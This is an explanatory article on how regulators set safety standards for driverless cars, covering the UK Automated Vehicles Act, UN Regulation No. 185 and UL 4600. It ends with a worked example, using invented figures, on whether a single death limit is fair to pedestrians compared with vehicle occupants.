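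This leaves a lot of room for judgement. Proposed guidance, also on GlobalAutoRegs, lets manufacturers explain what they mean by a competent and careful driver, without favouring any approach. One company might compare crash rates and another reaction times, so both could satisfy the regulator with cars that are not equally safe.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which became law on 20 May 2024, requires safety principles intended to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and to make roads safer overall. The government points out that a careful and competent driver is a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. The draft principles, in the UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), were open for comment until 9 September 2026. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated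 vehicles* expects full implementation of the Act only in the second half of 2027.

Some people who responded to an earlier call for evidence wanted a stricter standard, since a machine doesn't get tired. The government replied that nobody has defined a measurable one, and that extra requirements would delay cars that could already save lives. It also considered and rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Early fleets will be too small to show whether they meet such a target, human crash rates vary between roads, and collision figures arrive only after the government has authorised the car.

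The draft principles therefore focus on behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, obeying traffic law and adapting to the weather. Judging behaviour has an advantage over measuring crash rates, because an examiner can fail a car that drives past a stopped school bus even if no child is hurt. But a driving test is too short to reveal a fault that occurs once in a million miles.

UL 4600, a voluntary American standard first published in 2020, also uses a safety case. It sets out what the case should cover and calls for independent assessment, but it sets no maximum crash rate. The developer has to state what risk is acceptable and defend that choice.

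| Approach | Required level of safety | Who reviews it | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | At least a competent and careful human driver, with no unreasonable risk | National approval authority | Countries can object until the end of January 2027 |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | At least careful and competent human drivers, and safer roads overall | Secretary of State for Transport | In law, with safety principles in draft |
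| UL 4600 | A level that the developer states and justifies | Independent assessor | Voluntary |

Regulators are still working out what should happen when a car requests help. GlobalAutoRegs lists a UK paper from October 2026 that discusses possible new requirements for cars whose expected remote support doesn't arrive. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road safety group have proposed that a car handing control to its user should keep driving safely until the handover is complete, and fall back to a stop if the user isn't ready in time. In the United States, NHTSA is collecting comments until July 2027 on voluntary guidance that may cover safety cases and remote assistance.

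### Can one limit be fair to everyone?

Suppose human drivers in a city cause 100 deaths a year (an invented figure), and the city can replace them with one of two driverless car designs, A or B. Design B drives more slowly near pedestrians, which leads to more crashes with other vehicles.

| | Deaths of people in vehicles | Deaths of pedestrians | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 60 | 40 | 100 |
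| Design A | 20 | 45 | 65 |
| Design B | 30 | 38 | 68 |

Both designs would meet a single limit of 70 deaths a year, and design A has the lower total. But design A kills five more pedestrians a year than human drivers do, while the people in the cars get all the benefit.

Supporters of a single limit can argue that most people both walk and ride. Someone who didn't know which they would be doing on the day of an accident would choose A, because it gives them the best chance of surviving. Every life also counts equally under a single limit, and anyone can see whether a company has met it.

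Critics can answer that people don't walk and ride in equal amounts. Children and people who can't afford the fares face more of the danger and get less of the benefit. Pedestrians also haven't agreed to the risk, as passengers do by getting into the car. This argument from consent is weaker than it seems, because pedestrians never agreed to the risk from human drivers either, but that doesn't justify adding to their risk for someone else's convenience.

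A second limit, requiring that no group be worse off than before, would rule out A and allow B, which leads to three more deaths a year. Accepting those deaths seems reasonable to avoid putting pedestrians at greater risk for other people's safety. If B led to 90 deaths instead of 68, the second limit would be much harder to defend. The disagreement is therefore partly about how many lives it is right to give up for a fairer distribution of risk, which can't be settled by calculating probabilities.

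The UK's draft principles partly support the critics. The consultation says that overall road safety gains should not come at the expense of any group, but the principle itself rules out only a "disproportionate increase in risk" to a group. Design A raises pedestrian deaths by 12.5%, and the draft gives no figure for deciding whether that is disproportionate.

Even a limit for each group can be unfair if it applies per mile. Suppose cars may kill at most one pedestrian per 100 million miles. A district where they drive a million miles a year could then expect up to one death a century, while a district next to their depot, where they drive ten million, could expect up to one every ten years. A regulator could cap the total for each district instead, but the company might then withdraw from places where people need the service.

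Separate limits are also harder to check. If pedestrians account for a fifth of road deaths, driverless cars would have to drive nearly 1.4 billion miles without a pedestrian death to show that they kill no more pedestrians than human drivers do. The same test for all road deaths together would take 275 million miles without a death. A regulator that wants to protect pedestrians sooner has to look at behaviour that comes before a death, such as how fast a car passes a parked van that could hide a child.
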